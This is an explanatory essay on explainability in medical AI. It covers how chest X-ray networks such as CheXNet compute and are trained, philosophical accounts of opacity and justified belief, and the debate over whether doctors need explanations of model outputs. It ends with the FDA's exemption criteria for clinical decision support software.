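# Explainability in medical AI and whether opaque models can give justified knowledge

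## How a diagnostic network works and in what sense it is opaque

Explainability in medical AI concerns whether people can understand why a computer system gives a particular answer about a patient. The question became pressing with deep learning, in which an automatic procedure adjusts millions of numbers inside a program until its answers fit a large set of solved cases. Deep-learning systems analyse scans, estimate a patient's risk of illness and suggest treatments. Nobody, not even the engineers who build them, can follow in full how one gets from a scan to an answer. Some philosophers, doctors and regulators conclude that a doctor should have an explanation before relying on the answer. Others hold that a good record in proper tests is enough. The dispute involves older questions from epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, about what a person needs in order to know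 something and whether a source whose workings nobody can follow could provide it.

### From pixels to a score

*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) described a network that takes a frontal chest X-ray and returns a single score for pneumonia. Its underlying design, an image network called DenseNet-121, is still in use. *CheXPoT* (2026), a method for correcting machine-written radiology reports, uses DenseNet-121 to score 14 chest findings because it did better than four alternatives on validation images. *C²A* (2026) builds a new chest X-ray classifier on DenseNet-121.

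Software first shrinks the X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, so what enters the network is a grid of 50,176 brightness values. The grid passes through 121 layers of small calculating units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and puts the sum through a fixed function. Take a unit with two inputs, 0.8 and 0.2, weights of 2 and −1, and a bias of −0.5:

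sum = (2 × 0.8) + (−1 × 0.2) − 0.5 = 0.9

output = 1 / (1 + e^−0.9) ≈ 0.71

The function in the second line, the sigmoid, maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1, and CheXNet applies it at the end to produce the score. Units in the earlier layers use a simpler function, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

Developers must choose the threshold at which a network's score counts as a finding. An output of 0.71 counts as pneumonia if the threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.8. *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) uses a common method, which is to choose the threshold with the highest F1 on validation images for each abnormality and keep it fixed for the final test. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive calls that are right) and recall (the share of real cases that the model catches). It does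 not account for how much worse it is to miss a pneumonia than to treat a healthy person for one, so the threshold implies a judgment about harm, whether or not anyone made it deliberately.

In the worked example, the weights can be read as reasons if the inputs have names. Suppose 0.8 measures haziness in the lower lung and 0.2 measures how sharply the edge of the heart stands out. Then haze counts for pneumonia, a sharp heart border counts against it, and haze counts twice as much. CheXNet's weights can't be read this way, because nobody gave its inner quantities such meanings. The first layer takes in pixel brightnesses, later layers take in the outputs of earlier units, and the training procedure set all the weights without regard to whether a radiologist has a word for the result. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) states that such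 models contain no explicit representations of physical quantities. A single weight also has no fixed effect on the final score, since raising it can increase the score for one patient and lower it for another, depending on the outputs of the other units.

The computation is also large. DenseNet-121 has about 8 million parameters, according to *Comparison and Benchmarking of AI Models and Frameworks on Mobile Devices* (2020), and *High Frequency Residual Learning for Multi-Scale Image Classification* (2019) reports that it uses 2.8 billion arithmetic operations to process one image of this size. A person doing one operation a second, without sleeping, would need about 89 years to get the correct score, and still might not know why it was high. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* makes this point about neural networks generally. Someone with the weights and the input can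 trace every unit's response and predict the classification, but it remains unclear why the network classifies successfully or how much each unit contributed.

### How training sets the weights

Rajpurkar and colleagues worked with 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. The training labels came from a program that an earlier team had run over the radiologists' written reports to extract the names of up to 14 diseases. An image counted as positive if pneumonia was among them. Strictly speaking, the network therefore learned to predict what the program had found in the report about an image. Extracting labels automatically is still normal practice. Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, trained a similar network on 167,291 images with such labels and counted "uncertain" as negative.

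Training starts from an initial set of weights, which for CheXNet came from a network already trained on ordinary photographs. It then runs a small batch of labelled images through the network, measures how far the scores are from the labels, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The measure of error, or loss, is essentially minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the right answer. If the patient had pneumonia, a score of 0.71 gives a loss of 0.34, and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30.

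In one training step on the two-input unit, the output of 0.71 is 0.29 below the label of 1. With a step size of 0.1, the first weight rises by 0.1 × 0.29 × 0.8, from 2 to about 2.023. The second weight rises from −1 to about −0.994, and the bias from −0.5 to about −0.471. The same inputs now give 0.72. CheXNet's training repeatedly made similar corrections over 98,637 images, though with a more elaborate rule for the step size. Each finished weight results from a great many tiny corrections, and nobody can tell from the weight which patients influenced it or why.

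A network with millions of weights can fit its training cases without learning anything that applies to new ones. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, give the extreme case of a deep network trained on pure noise, which fits the training sample very well but fails on new samples. Because of this problem, called overfitting, developers set aside a test set that plays no part in choosing the model, though this leaves fewer cases for training. The statistical guarantee from testing covers only new cases drawn from the same population as the old ones, and patients at a different hospital may come from a different population.

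Rajpurkar and colleagues set aside 420 images for their test and had four radiologists label them. They had no independent proof of who had pneumonia, so they scored each of the five readers (the four radiologists and CheXNet) against the labels of the other four. CheXNet's F1 score was 0.435 and the radiologists' average was 0.387. The difference is real on this test, but both scores are low, and they measure agreement among readers.

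Doctors more often want to know a model's sensitivity, specificity and calibration. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. A model is well calibrated if its scores match how often the disease occurs, so that about 70 of every 100 patients with a score of 0.7 have it. Lowering the threshold for flagging a patient raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, but does not change calibration.

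A network's score lies between 0 and 1 but may be poorly calibrated as a probability. Pneumonia was rare in the data that Rajpurkar and colleagues used, so their loss gave errors on positive images extra weight, in proportion to the share of negative ones. If one image in a hundred is positive, errors on positive images count 99 times as much as errors on negative ones. A network that minimised this loss perfectly would then give a score of 0.5 to an image that carried no information, where the true chance of pneumonia is 1%, and its score of 0.71 would correspond to a chance of about 2.4%. The weighting doesn't harm the ranking of patients, and developers can rescale the scores afterwards. But a doctor who read the raw 0.71 as a 71% chance would be badly wrong and couldn't tell this from the score.

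These measures depend on the patients as well as the network. Wang and colleagues used patients' earlier hospital notes to estimate how likely each finding was before the X-ray, and found that the classifier tended to do worse on patients who were already likely to have the finding.

### What opacity means

The standard definition of opacity comes from the philosophy of computer simulation, and Buijsman and Durán apply it to machine learning. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if, at t, X does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements. The process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

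Two imaginary products illustrate the definitions. One is a risk score for pneumonia that adds up points for five facts about the patient, such as age and breathing rate. The company that sells it keeps the points secret. The other is a network of CheXNet's size whose owners have published all its weights, code and training images.

The secret score is opaque to the doctor who uses it but not to the company's statistician. It would stop being opaque to the doctor if the company published the points, so it was never essentially opaque to anyone who can add. The network is still opaque to the doctor, the statistician and its own engineers even though it has been published.

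The network seems to be essentially opaque in the sense Humphreys applies to simulations, since no human can examine and justify every step in 89 years of arithmetic. Each operation is simple and open to view, but the definition concerns all of them together, and a limited lifespan and memory are presumably part of human nature. Humphreys concedes, however, that if mathematicians found an exact solution to equations that now require a simulation, the link between model and result would no longer be opaque. The same should hold for networks. Nobody can survey the long route from pixels to score, but there could still be a shorter description of what the network does.

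Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that "epistemically relevant element" is too vague for the definition to work. If the process is divided coarsely, into an input image and an output score, it has only a few elements and everyone knows them, so nothing is opaque. But it is doubtful that any single multiplication in the process is a relevant element. Requiring the elements to be relevant to the particular person doesn't help, since a process would then become transparent to anyone who didn't care how it worked. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, also argues that opacity comes in degrees.

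This seems right for medicine, where a doctor who asks why a score is high does not want a list of multiplications. It also separates the two products better, since the secret score would be easy to understand if one could see it, whereas one can look up any part of the published network and still struggle to understand it. Humphreys's definition can probably survive the objection if a person's role, rather than their curiosity, determines what is relevant. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, restates it along these lines for today's language models: the decision-maker or responsible agent cannot survey the steps from input to output in time. A doctor with a patient waiting is such an agent, and the relevant steps are those that bear on whether this score is right about this patient.

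The remedy for opacity depends on its source. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources: secrecy on the part of a company or state, a person's lack of skill in reading code or statistics, and mathematics on too large a scale for human reasoning to follow. The risk score is opaque because it is secret, and disclosure would fix that. A doctor has trouble understanding the published network partly for lack of skill, and a programming course would help with that part. The rest of the difficulty comes from scale. The network's own engineers face it too, and neither disclosure nor education removes it. A commercial network is usually opaque for all three reasons, so a hospital that gains access to the code may learn less than it hoped.

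Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of skill and distinguishes three levels at which a knowledgeable person can still lack knowledge of a system: which algorithm it follows (functional transparency), how the code carries out that algorithm (structural transparency), and what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data (run transparency). In machine learning, the first level covers two algorithms, the one that does the learning and the one that the learning produces. For the published network, textbooks describe the learning algorithm, and the code can be read as a long series of weighted sums. A knowledgeable person would still lack the learned algorithm, meaning some rule, at a higher level than the sums, by which the network tells pneumonia from everything else.

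Run transparency matters even for very simple models. Suppose the hospital's software records breaths per half-minute, but the risk score expects breaths per minute. The statistician who wrote the score knows its algorithm and code perfectly but would still have no idea why it was missing sick patients. An X-ray machine that stored images with black and white reversed could also ruin the network's output without changing any of its weights. These cases support Creel's argument that having one level of transparency does not guarantee having another.

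Hospitals' equipment and patients change over time, so developers retrain models to keep performance from declining. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes a doctor who enters one patient's findings and gets diagnosis x. After the developers update the system, the same findings from a second patient, alike in every relevant respect, yield diagnosis y. Hatherley uses the term *update opacity* for the problem that experts who inspect the model cannot explain why the current version gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. The newer diagnosis may be the worse one, since an update that improves a model on average can make it worse for some cases. Two hospitals that retrain the same product on their own patients can also get different diagnoses for the same findings at the same time.

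If the company that sells the risk score raises the points for age from one to two, anyone who has both versions can see what changed and for whom. People can't learn this by comparing 8 million old parameters with 8 million new ones. Hatherley classes update opacity as a subtype of *inference opacity*, Anders Søgaard's term for experts' inability to say why a given input leads to a given output. Søgaard uses *training opacity* for the inability to say how the training data led to the parameters. Hatherley's classification suggests that update opacity has no separate cause, since someone who fully understood both versions would understand the difference. Update opacity matters in practice because doctors learn from experience when a system tends to be right. Hatherley cites experiments by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which updates disrupted what users had learned, and the joint performance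 of people and system fell until the users had relearned it.

### Transparency, interpretability and explanation

Writers on medical AI often use these words interchangeably, but the two imaginary products show why they shouldn't. Transparency is what a given person can know about a system's workings, at any of Creel's levels. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow directly from input to output. Creel discusses a test for this from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, which a model passes if a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in a reasonable time. The secret score passes because anyone who had the points could add them up at the bedside, yet it is not transparent to the doctor. The published network is transparent in its code but fails the test, because its calculations would take a person decades.

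An explanation is an account of why a model produced a particular output. The calculation itself can serve as the explanation if the model is interpretable. If the model is opaque, someone has to produce the explanation after training by a separate method, so it is called post hoc. CheXNet came with a post hoc explanation in the form of a heat map, laid over the X-ray to mark the areas that counted most towards the score. The heat map gives a doctor some explanation of the score but doesn't make the network more interpretable. Nor does having an explanation guarantee that it is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes what the network computed.

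### Knowledge and justification

Suppose a doctor glances at a score of 0.71, comes to believe that the patient has pneumonia, and is right. Being right isn't enough for the doctor to know it, since a doctor who tossed a coin would also be right some of the time. Knowledge seems to be true belief with something added, and the main candidate is justification, which is whatever makes a belief reasonable or well founded rather than merely true. On the analysis that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* calls "traditional", a person knows a claim if and only if the claim is true, the person believes it, and the person is justified in believing it. The encyclopedia adds that the label is a convenient fiction, because the people who spelled out the analysis were mostly its twentieth-century critics.

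The best-known objection to defining knowledge as justified true belief is Edmund Gettier's, from 1963. In a medical case of the same kind, a doctor reads a careful report of pneumonia in a patient's file, but a clerk has misfiled the report, which describes somebody else's X-ray. By coincidence, the patient also has pneumonia. The doctor's belief is true and seems justified, but most people hesitate to call it knowledge because the doctor was lucky. Epistemologists have proposed many repairs to the definition, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*, there is no consensus that any of them succeeds. Some epistemologists have given up on analysing knowledge into parts. Justification still matters in medicine, since a doctor has to decide what to believe before finding out whether it is true. The disagreement over opaque models is largely about whether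 justification requires the doctor to see why a score is right, or whether it can be enough that scores of this kind are usually right.

A network like CheXNet raises three distinct questions. The first is whether a doctor may rely on its output, meaning believe it or act on it. This question concerns a particular doctor, a patient and the available evidence. Similar questions are older than such networks. For example, Humphreys mentions the long dispute over whether users of a scientific instrument must know what goes on inside it before trusting its display.

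Another question is whether the network itself contains knowledge. On the traditional analysis, knowledge requires a believer, and it is far from clear that a chest X-ray classifier believes anything. Someone might still say that it contains knowledge because its weights produce right answers that nobody wrote into it, but they must be using the word in another sense. A doctor could be entitled to rely on the classifier's score whether or not the network contains knowledge.

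Buijsman and Durán report a distinction between explaining the process that led to a prediction and explaining the phenomenon that the model predicts. A complete account of CheXNet's arithmetic would not by itself explain pneumonia. A model can also predict well by relying on facts other than the ones people hoped to learn about. Wang and colleagues cite work by Luke Oakden-Rayner and others on models that detect a collapsed lung, whose apparent success came partly from patients who already had a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. A model can score highly on such patients without helping anyone learn what a collapsed lung looks like before treatment.

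## Why doctors are told to ask for explanations

Doctors are often reluctant to use the output of an AI system, even an accurate one, if nobody can tell them why the system produced it. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, describes two opposing views on whether doctors need such an explanation. On the Explanation View, a doctor is justified in using an opaque output in a medical decision only if given a post hoc explanation that makes it possible to understand why the system produced it. On the Validation View, a doctor is justified in using the output if the system has passed the safety and reliability tests that apply to medical drugs and devices.

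The Explanation View states a necessary condition and the Validation View a sufficient one. They conflict when a system has passed its tests but comes without explanations. A doctor may use such a system on the Validation View but not on the Explanation View. Both views could be false. A doctor might need something besides validation that isn't an explanation of the output, such as a description of the patients on whom the developers tested the system. Holm uses the name Insufficiency Claim for the idea that an accurate and reliable source may not be enough. Anyone who holds the Explanation View has to accept this claim, but someone can accept the claim and reject the view.

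Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers that argue for or against requiring explanations, and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. They conclude that the arguments count against opaque systems that make decisions alone, but do not show that explanations are necessary when a doctor decides. They complain that many writers treat using an opaque model as if it meant obeying it. Much of the case for explanations rests on four arguments, which would prove quite different things if they were sound.

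### Catching errors

Even a good model is sometimes wrong, and the doctor may be the last person who can notice before the error harms someone.

1. A doctor who uses a model should catch the outputs that are wrong for the patient at hand.
2. A doctor can catch a wrong output only by seeing the reasons for it.
3. So a doctor should not use an output without seeing the reasons for it.

In a well-known example, a model that predicted how severe a patient's pneumonia would be treated asthma as a sign of lower risk, because hospitals had given patients with asthma intensive care and they had done well. A doctor who saw only the low score might send the patient home, but seeing that asthma had lowered it would make the doctor suspicious. Blackman and Veerapen quote the philosopher Alex John London's reply that the model predicted the risk of death under standard care, and that with data on treatments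 even a simple model would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. That may be true, but it would not have helped a doctor who used the model to decide who needed intensive care.

Still, premise 2 is too strong, since doctors can also find errors by comparing an output with their own examination, a second test or the patient's history. A doctor who counts the patient's breaths would discover the half-minute recording mistake without knowing anything about the model. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, make a similar point about a bank that refuses a mortgage because of a wrong figure in its files. The easiest remedy is to check the file with the applicant.

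Seeing the reasons for a prediction can also mislead. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that is 95% accurate and predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for a man called Yaojun. The explanation is that the prediction would have been different if he were not vegan. This sounds sensible, because vegan diets tend to be low in iron and a lack of iron causes fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder whose sufferers tend to have too much iron, so he can argue that he is probably one of the 5% whom the model gets wrong. Thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue, however, so the prediction may be right even though the reason for it was bad.

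A doctor who reads explanations will therefore reject some correct outputs along with the wrong ones. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question about 100 patients and gets 95 right. If the explanations lead the doctor to overrule four of the five wrong answers and six of the right ones, 95 − 6 + 4 = 93 answers will be right, which is worse than following the model every time. The argument requires doctors to be good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and Blackman and Veerapen cite evidence that they struggle to do so. This leaves the weaker claim that an explanation sometimes reveals an error that would otherwise have been missed.

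### Sharing the decision

Holm bases the demand for explanations mainly on shared decision-making, the ideal that doctor and patient deliberate together on the best available evidence and that the patient's values inform the choice.

1. A patient should be able to share in decisions about treatment.
2. A patient can share in a decision only if someone can say why one option is better than the others.
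3. If the recommendation comes from an opaque model, nobody can say this without an explanation of the model's output.
4. So a doctor should not bring an opaque recommendation into a shared decision without an explanation of it.

In the standard example, from *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch imagine a network with access to millions of patient records and the research literature. It estimates the risk of an aggressive type of breast cancer far more accurately than any human expert. It uses hundreds of variables, and nobody knows why they are correlated with the disease. A doctor asks a patient called Mary some questions, enters her answers, and gets a risk of 92%. Bjerring and Busch hold that doctors are obliged, other things being equal, to follow a source more reliable than they are, so the doctor accepts the figure and tells Mary. When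 she asks why her risk is so high, the doctor can only say that the system is very accurate.

The network can also rank treatments by their likelihood of success. It rates the surgical removal of both breasts as likely to succeed, and chemotherapy and hormonal treatment as unlikely to. The doctor can go through the side effects of each treatment with Mary. But medicine doesn't understand this cancer well, and the doctor doesn't know why surgery ranked so far above the others. If Mary strongly prefers hormonal treatment, she would want to know why it is likely to fail before giving it up for an operation that will change her life, and nobody can tell her. Bjerring and Busch conclude that she cannot make an informed and rational decision. They do not say that the system prevents the doctor from respecting her values, since the two can still discuss what matters to her and look for another treatment.

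Critics mostly attack premise 2. They argue that informed consent requires patients to know the risks and benefits of a treatment and has never required them to know how it works. Blackman and Veerapen add that doctors often call an illness idiopathic, meaning that it has no known cause, or diagnose it by ruling out everything else, and hardly anyone thinks these patients can't consent to treatment. They also argue that a doctor with other grounds for choosing a treatment can explain those to the patient, while a doctor without them couldn't assess the model's explanation either, so it would be useless.

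Neither half of the dilemma quite fits Mary's case. Her doctor's other knowledge is not enough to choose between X and Z, but a doctor with no independent grounds for a choice may still recognise a good reason when given one. If the explanation were that her tumour lacks the receptors that hormonal treatment acts on, any cancer doctor would understand it and could pass it on.

Premise 3 looks weaker to me than premise 2 does to its critics.

 

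Mary wants to know why Z would probably fail against her cancer. A post hoc explanation addresses why the network gave Z a low score, which may not answer her question. A faithful explanation might consist of 1,237 patient variables and their ranges, and Bjerring and Busch themselves doubt that anyone could put such a list to practical use. Mary could, however, learn a great deal from a trial that compared X with Z in women like her, without anyone looking inside the network. Her case gives a strong reason to want medical grounds for a recommendation, but it supports the Explanation View only to the extent that explanations of outputs supply such grounds.

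### Justified belief and justified action

Mary's doctor might lack a justified belief that X is the treatment most likely to succeed, or might have that belief but lack a justification for acting on it. In Bjerring and Busch's case, the belief seems justified, because they assume that the system is more reliable than any expert. Holm likewise accepts that validation can give a doctor good reason to think a system is right, and sometimes even justifies deferring to it. On Holm's account, shared decision-making adds the need for an explanation.

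A small change to the case supports this reading. Bjerring and Busch acknowledge that patients differ in how much they want to be involved. Suppose Mary says she doesn't care about the reasons and wants whatever is most likely to save her life. The doctor could then presumably go ahead with X. The evidence that X will work is the same in both cases, so the doctor in the original case lacked a justification for acting.

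A real doctor might have both problems. Each woman in the records received one course of treatment, and nobody observed how she would have done on another. If doctors had mostly given Z to women who were too ill for surgery, Z would look worse than it is. The network could then predict patients' outcomes very accurately and still rank the treatments wrongly. An explanation that revealed this would undermine the doctor's belief, but so would a careful check of where the data came from.

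Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that opaque models are less of a problem for knowledge than many scholars think, because evidence of reliability can justify believing their results. But they concede that a justified belief does not by itself justify a doctor in acting. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) give an example in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, a commentary on the article. An algorithm's diagnosis may justify a doctor in believing that a patient has cancer, but not in giving chemotherapy, which requires further moral considerations.

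This gap also exists when doctors fully understand the evidence. A biopsy that every pathologist understands doesn't settle whether a frail ninety-year-old should have chemotherapy. Holm makes the general point with a patient called Hannah, who might reject a treatment because it would end an activity she loves or because her religion forbids it. Neither a prediction nor an explanation of it can supply that part of the reasoning.

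Véliz and colleagues also warn that questions of knowledge and morality are not always easy to separate in medicine. In Mary's ranking, for example, "success" could mean surviving for five years, going five years without the cancer coming back, or living in a condition that Mary would find acceptable. Somebody chose one of these meanings when building the system, so the claim that X is most likely to succeed is not purely factual. The doctor needs to know which one was chosen, and the developers could state this without explaining any individual output.

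### Answering for the decision

Patients can seldom check medical claims for themselves, so they rely on the doctor's expertise. Funer (2022) argues in *The Deception of Certainty* that expertise enables a doctor to give advice, but that the advice is legitimate only because the patient can ask for the reasoning behind it. A patient who finds a doctor's thinking obscure can question the doctor about it, but nobody can question an opaque model's output in this way.

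1. A doctor must be able to give patients and colleagues good reasons for a decision.
2. The fact that a reliable model recommended a course of action is not a good enough reason for taking it.
3. So a doctor who follows a model must know the reasons behind its recommendation.

The obvious reply to premise 2 is that doctors already give reasons of this kind. Blackman and Veerapen compare opaque models with clinical guidelines, where about half of the recommendations rest on expert opinion without direct evidence. A doctor who weighs a guideline against everything else known about the patient has acted responsibly, and Blackman and Veerapen think the same is true of a doctor who treats a model's output this way. They reject the more common comparison with MRI scanners because radiologists understand the physics of the scanners. The comparison with guidelines is imperfect, because doctors can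 at least ask the experts who wrote a guideline what they had in mind.

Funer's strongest example for premise 2 is a doctor who recommends one treatment when an opaque model recommends another. The doctor checks everything again and doesn't change their mind. Funer describes this as a stalemate because the doctor has no way to weigh their medical reasons against the model's record of accuracy.

But a record of accuracy does give some guidance. Suppose that, on a yes-or-no question, the model is right about 95% of patients and the doctor about 85%, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree about 18.5% of patients:

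model right, doctor wrong: 0.95 × 0.15 = 14.25%

doctor right, model wrong: 0.05 × 0.85 = 4.25%

The model is right in about 77% of the disagreements (14.25 / 18.5), so a doctor who sides with it can give a good reason. But the model would be wrong in almost a quarter of these cases, and the doctor couldn't say which. The 77% figure also assumes that the errors are independent, which is unlikely in practice. An explanation might help here, but so might a study of how past disagreements turned out.

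The calculation applies only to questions with a right answer. Funer is more concerned with decisions such as whether to continue life support, where people who agree on the facts may weigh the goals of treatment differently. A recommendation about such a decision contains value judgments, and doctors can't defend these if they can't identify them. Funer therefore proposes that doctors should need more insight into a model when the decision carries more moral weight. For decisions that are medical in a narrow sense, they could use the outputs of even opaque models much as they use guidelines. This proposal is more plausible than a single rule for all of medicine, and it gives up the Explanation View as a general claim.

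### Learning from the model

*Critical Engagement* (Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu, 2025) is about what explanations do for doctors. Doctors engage critically, in the paper's sense, when they assess the reasons for a model's recommendation, consider how those reasons bear on their own judgment, and decide whether to change that judgment, much as they would with a colleague's argument.

1. Doctors make better decisions and improve their skills if they can assess the reasons behind a model's recommendations.
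2. They can do this only if the model is interpretable or comes with a highly faithful explanation.
3. So hospitals have some reason to prefer such models.

In one of their cases, a doctor favours treatment X and the model recommends Y, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. The doctor investigates and learns that people of that ethnicity are more likely to have a genetic disposition to a certain disease, which the doctor had overlooked. The doctor switches to Y. Deferring to an opaque model would have led to the same treatment, but the doctor would have learned nothing that could help the next patient. In another case, a nurse has a gut feeling about a patient struggling to breathe. The model confirms it and identifies the breathing pattern responsible, so the nurse knows what to look for in future.

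If the model in the first case were opaque, the doctor would have to choose between their own judgment, which is probably worse, and a recommendation that contradicts it for unknown reasons. Lim and colleagues think that a doctor who defers may sacrifice some integrity. This seems overstated, because a doctor with good evidence that the model is more reliable has a reason to doubt their own judgment and can defer out of conviction.

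A more serious difficulty is that the reasons may be impossible to assess. Lim and colleagues discuss a patient, Hal, for whom a model recommends palliative care over chemotherapy. The explanation is that the model gave a lot of weight to Hal's interest in badminton. They reply that badminton might stand for an active life, and that the doctor could use it to start a conversation about what Hal values. That might be useful, but the doctor would be guessing at what badminton meant in the model. Holm reports a similar worry that people looking at heat maps tend to assume a model has picked up on whatever they themselves find important in the highlighted area.

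Premise 2 is also open to challenge, because a doctor can engage critically with any good argument, whether or not it describes what the model computed. A language model could write a medical justification for each recommendation. Lim and colleagues accept that this could work in principle, but compare such a system to a skilled rhetorician hired by a doctor to defend every decision, good or bad. Their comparison is persuasive if the system's job is only to defend the recommendation, but less so if the system also looks for objections.

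Critical engagement is a good reason to choose the more transparent of two equally accurate models, but the Explanation View requires a much stronger claim. Lim and colleagues do not claim that transparency is necessary for justified use, or even that it is always better overall. A hospital has to weigh transparency against accuracy, and in an emergency doctors may have no time for critical engagement. Lim and colleagues also leave open whether highly faithful explanations are possible for the models most worth using.

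### Different people, different explanations

Different people want different things from an explanation. Developers want technical detail that would mean little to most doctors. According to Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, doctors need causal and statistical detail that can justify an intervention, patients need a plausible account in everyday language, and regulators need evidence that makes a system accountable and open to audit. A heat map on a mammogram serves none of these three groups well. It shows the doctor which region was associated with the output, but not why that region supports the diagnosis.

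| Who | What they want to know | What the knowledge is for |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Which features lead to errors, and in which patients | Justified reliance: repairing the model |
| Doctors | Whether the output fits this patient, and what a treatment would change | Justified reliance, and being able to answer to the patient |
| Patients | Why this option and not another, and whether the decision was fair | Respect, fairness and the right to contest |
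| Regulators | How the model performs in different groups, and who is responsible for it | Justified reliance by the public, and fairness between groups |

Blackman and Veerapen think that these differences matter little, because a clinical explanation is meant for the doctor, who can put it into simpler words for the patient, as with a laboratory result. This works if the patient wants a simpler version of what the doctor wants, but often the patient wants something else. When an explanation is meant to help someone decide whether to rely on a model, it is one kind of evidence among others, and good tests might make it unnecessary. But respect for Mary may still require an honest account of why her doctor recommends an operation, even if hearing it would neither change her decision nor improve her chances.

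The right to contest a decision also differs from reliance. Huang and Grote distinguish contestability from justifying the use of a model. Justifying its use is a job for experts and concerns the model's record across a whole population, while contestability concerns one person and one decision. On their account, a decision is contestable if the person has information that can serve as a basis for demanding that someone revoke or review it. Information that shows a serious possibility of error is enough.

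Suppose a hospital uses a model to allocate scarce intensive-care beds, and a patient learns that the model would have given him a bed if he had been of a different race, with everything else the same. He has grounds to demand a review even if the model predicts survival very well and performs equally well in every racial group, because his complaint is about how it treated him. Validation can't replace this kind of information, and a single explanation chosen by the hospital might not provide it, because many such "if you had been different" statements are true of any one decision and the hospital could pick a harmless one. Huang and Grote suggest letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with the help of a trained case worker.

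For simplicity, they assume that the model makes the decision alone. Blackman and Veerapen argue that if a doctor makes the decision, the patient can still understand and appeal against the doctor's reasoning. That depends on how much reasoning the doctor did. If the doctor just followed the model's ranking, a patient who appeals will need to know the reasons for the ranking.

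## What regulators require doctors to be able to check

Regulators in the United States and Europe have written some of these demands into law, specifying what a doctor, a hospital or a patient must be able to see when a medical decision relies on software. The required information may be the reasons for one output, as the Explanation View requires, or evidence about the whole system, such as which patients' data it was trained on and how often it is wrong. The wording of a rule often leaves some doubt about which a developer must supply.

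### The American exemption for software that doctors can review

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease normally counts as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. Congress made an exception in 2016. As FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, the 21st Century Cures Act took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a device. The law firm Covington lists four criteria, and software must meet all of them to be exempt:

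1. It is not meant to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal from a laboratory test or monitoring system.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information.
3. Its purpose is to support or give recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose is to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them in deciding about a patient.

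Criterion 4, the review criterion, roughly requires developers to show doctors the basis for a recommendation. It comes closest to a legal demand for explanations, but software has to meet it only to avoid being regulated as a device. Doctors may still use software that fails it, but the developer must then meet the FDA's requirements for devices. That usually means giving the agency evidence that the product is safe and effective, or that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

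A network like CheXNet is a device however well anyone explains its scores, because it analyses an image. The imaginary pneumonia score, which adds up points for five facts, could meet the other criteria, but it fails the review criterion as long as the company keeps the points secret. Mary's network, which ranked her cancer treatments by their likelihood of success, would also be a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, another law firm's account of the FDA's current guidance, lists software that predicts a patient's response to treatment among the agency's examples of regulated devices.

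The statute doesn't define "basis". The FDA's 2022 guidance recommended that developers describe the software's logic in plain language, along with the data behind it and the results of clinical validation. It also recommended showing doctors the relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected inputs. Most of this is evidence about the system. The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026. According to Covington, the revision kept these recommendations but put more weight on usability, advising developers to prioritize the details that matter for the decision and avoid overloading the doctor.

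The revised guidance also repeatedly says that recommendations must rest on "well-understood and accepted sources", such as clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed literature. A doctor can look up a guideline and judge whether it fits the patient, and so check the medical grounds for a recommendation without knowing how the software works. There may be no such source for patterns that a deep network has found in a million patient records. Covington notes that the FDA does not address tools built on novel data or proprietary algorithms, and that the guidance does not mention AI, although the agency announced it as focused on AI. *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA published a separate discussion paper on generative AI in August.

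It is therefore unclear whether a post hoc explanation would satisfy the review criterion. A list of the five variables that most raised a patient's score might count as the basis for that score. But if the list did not accurately reflect how the model produced the score, the doctor would be reviewing something else. The criterion also concerns what the developer intends the software to enable, so it does not require evidence that doctors succeed in reviewing the basis.

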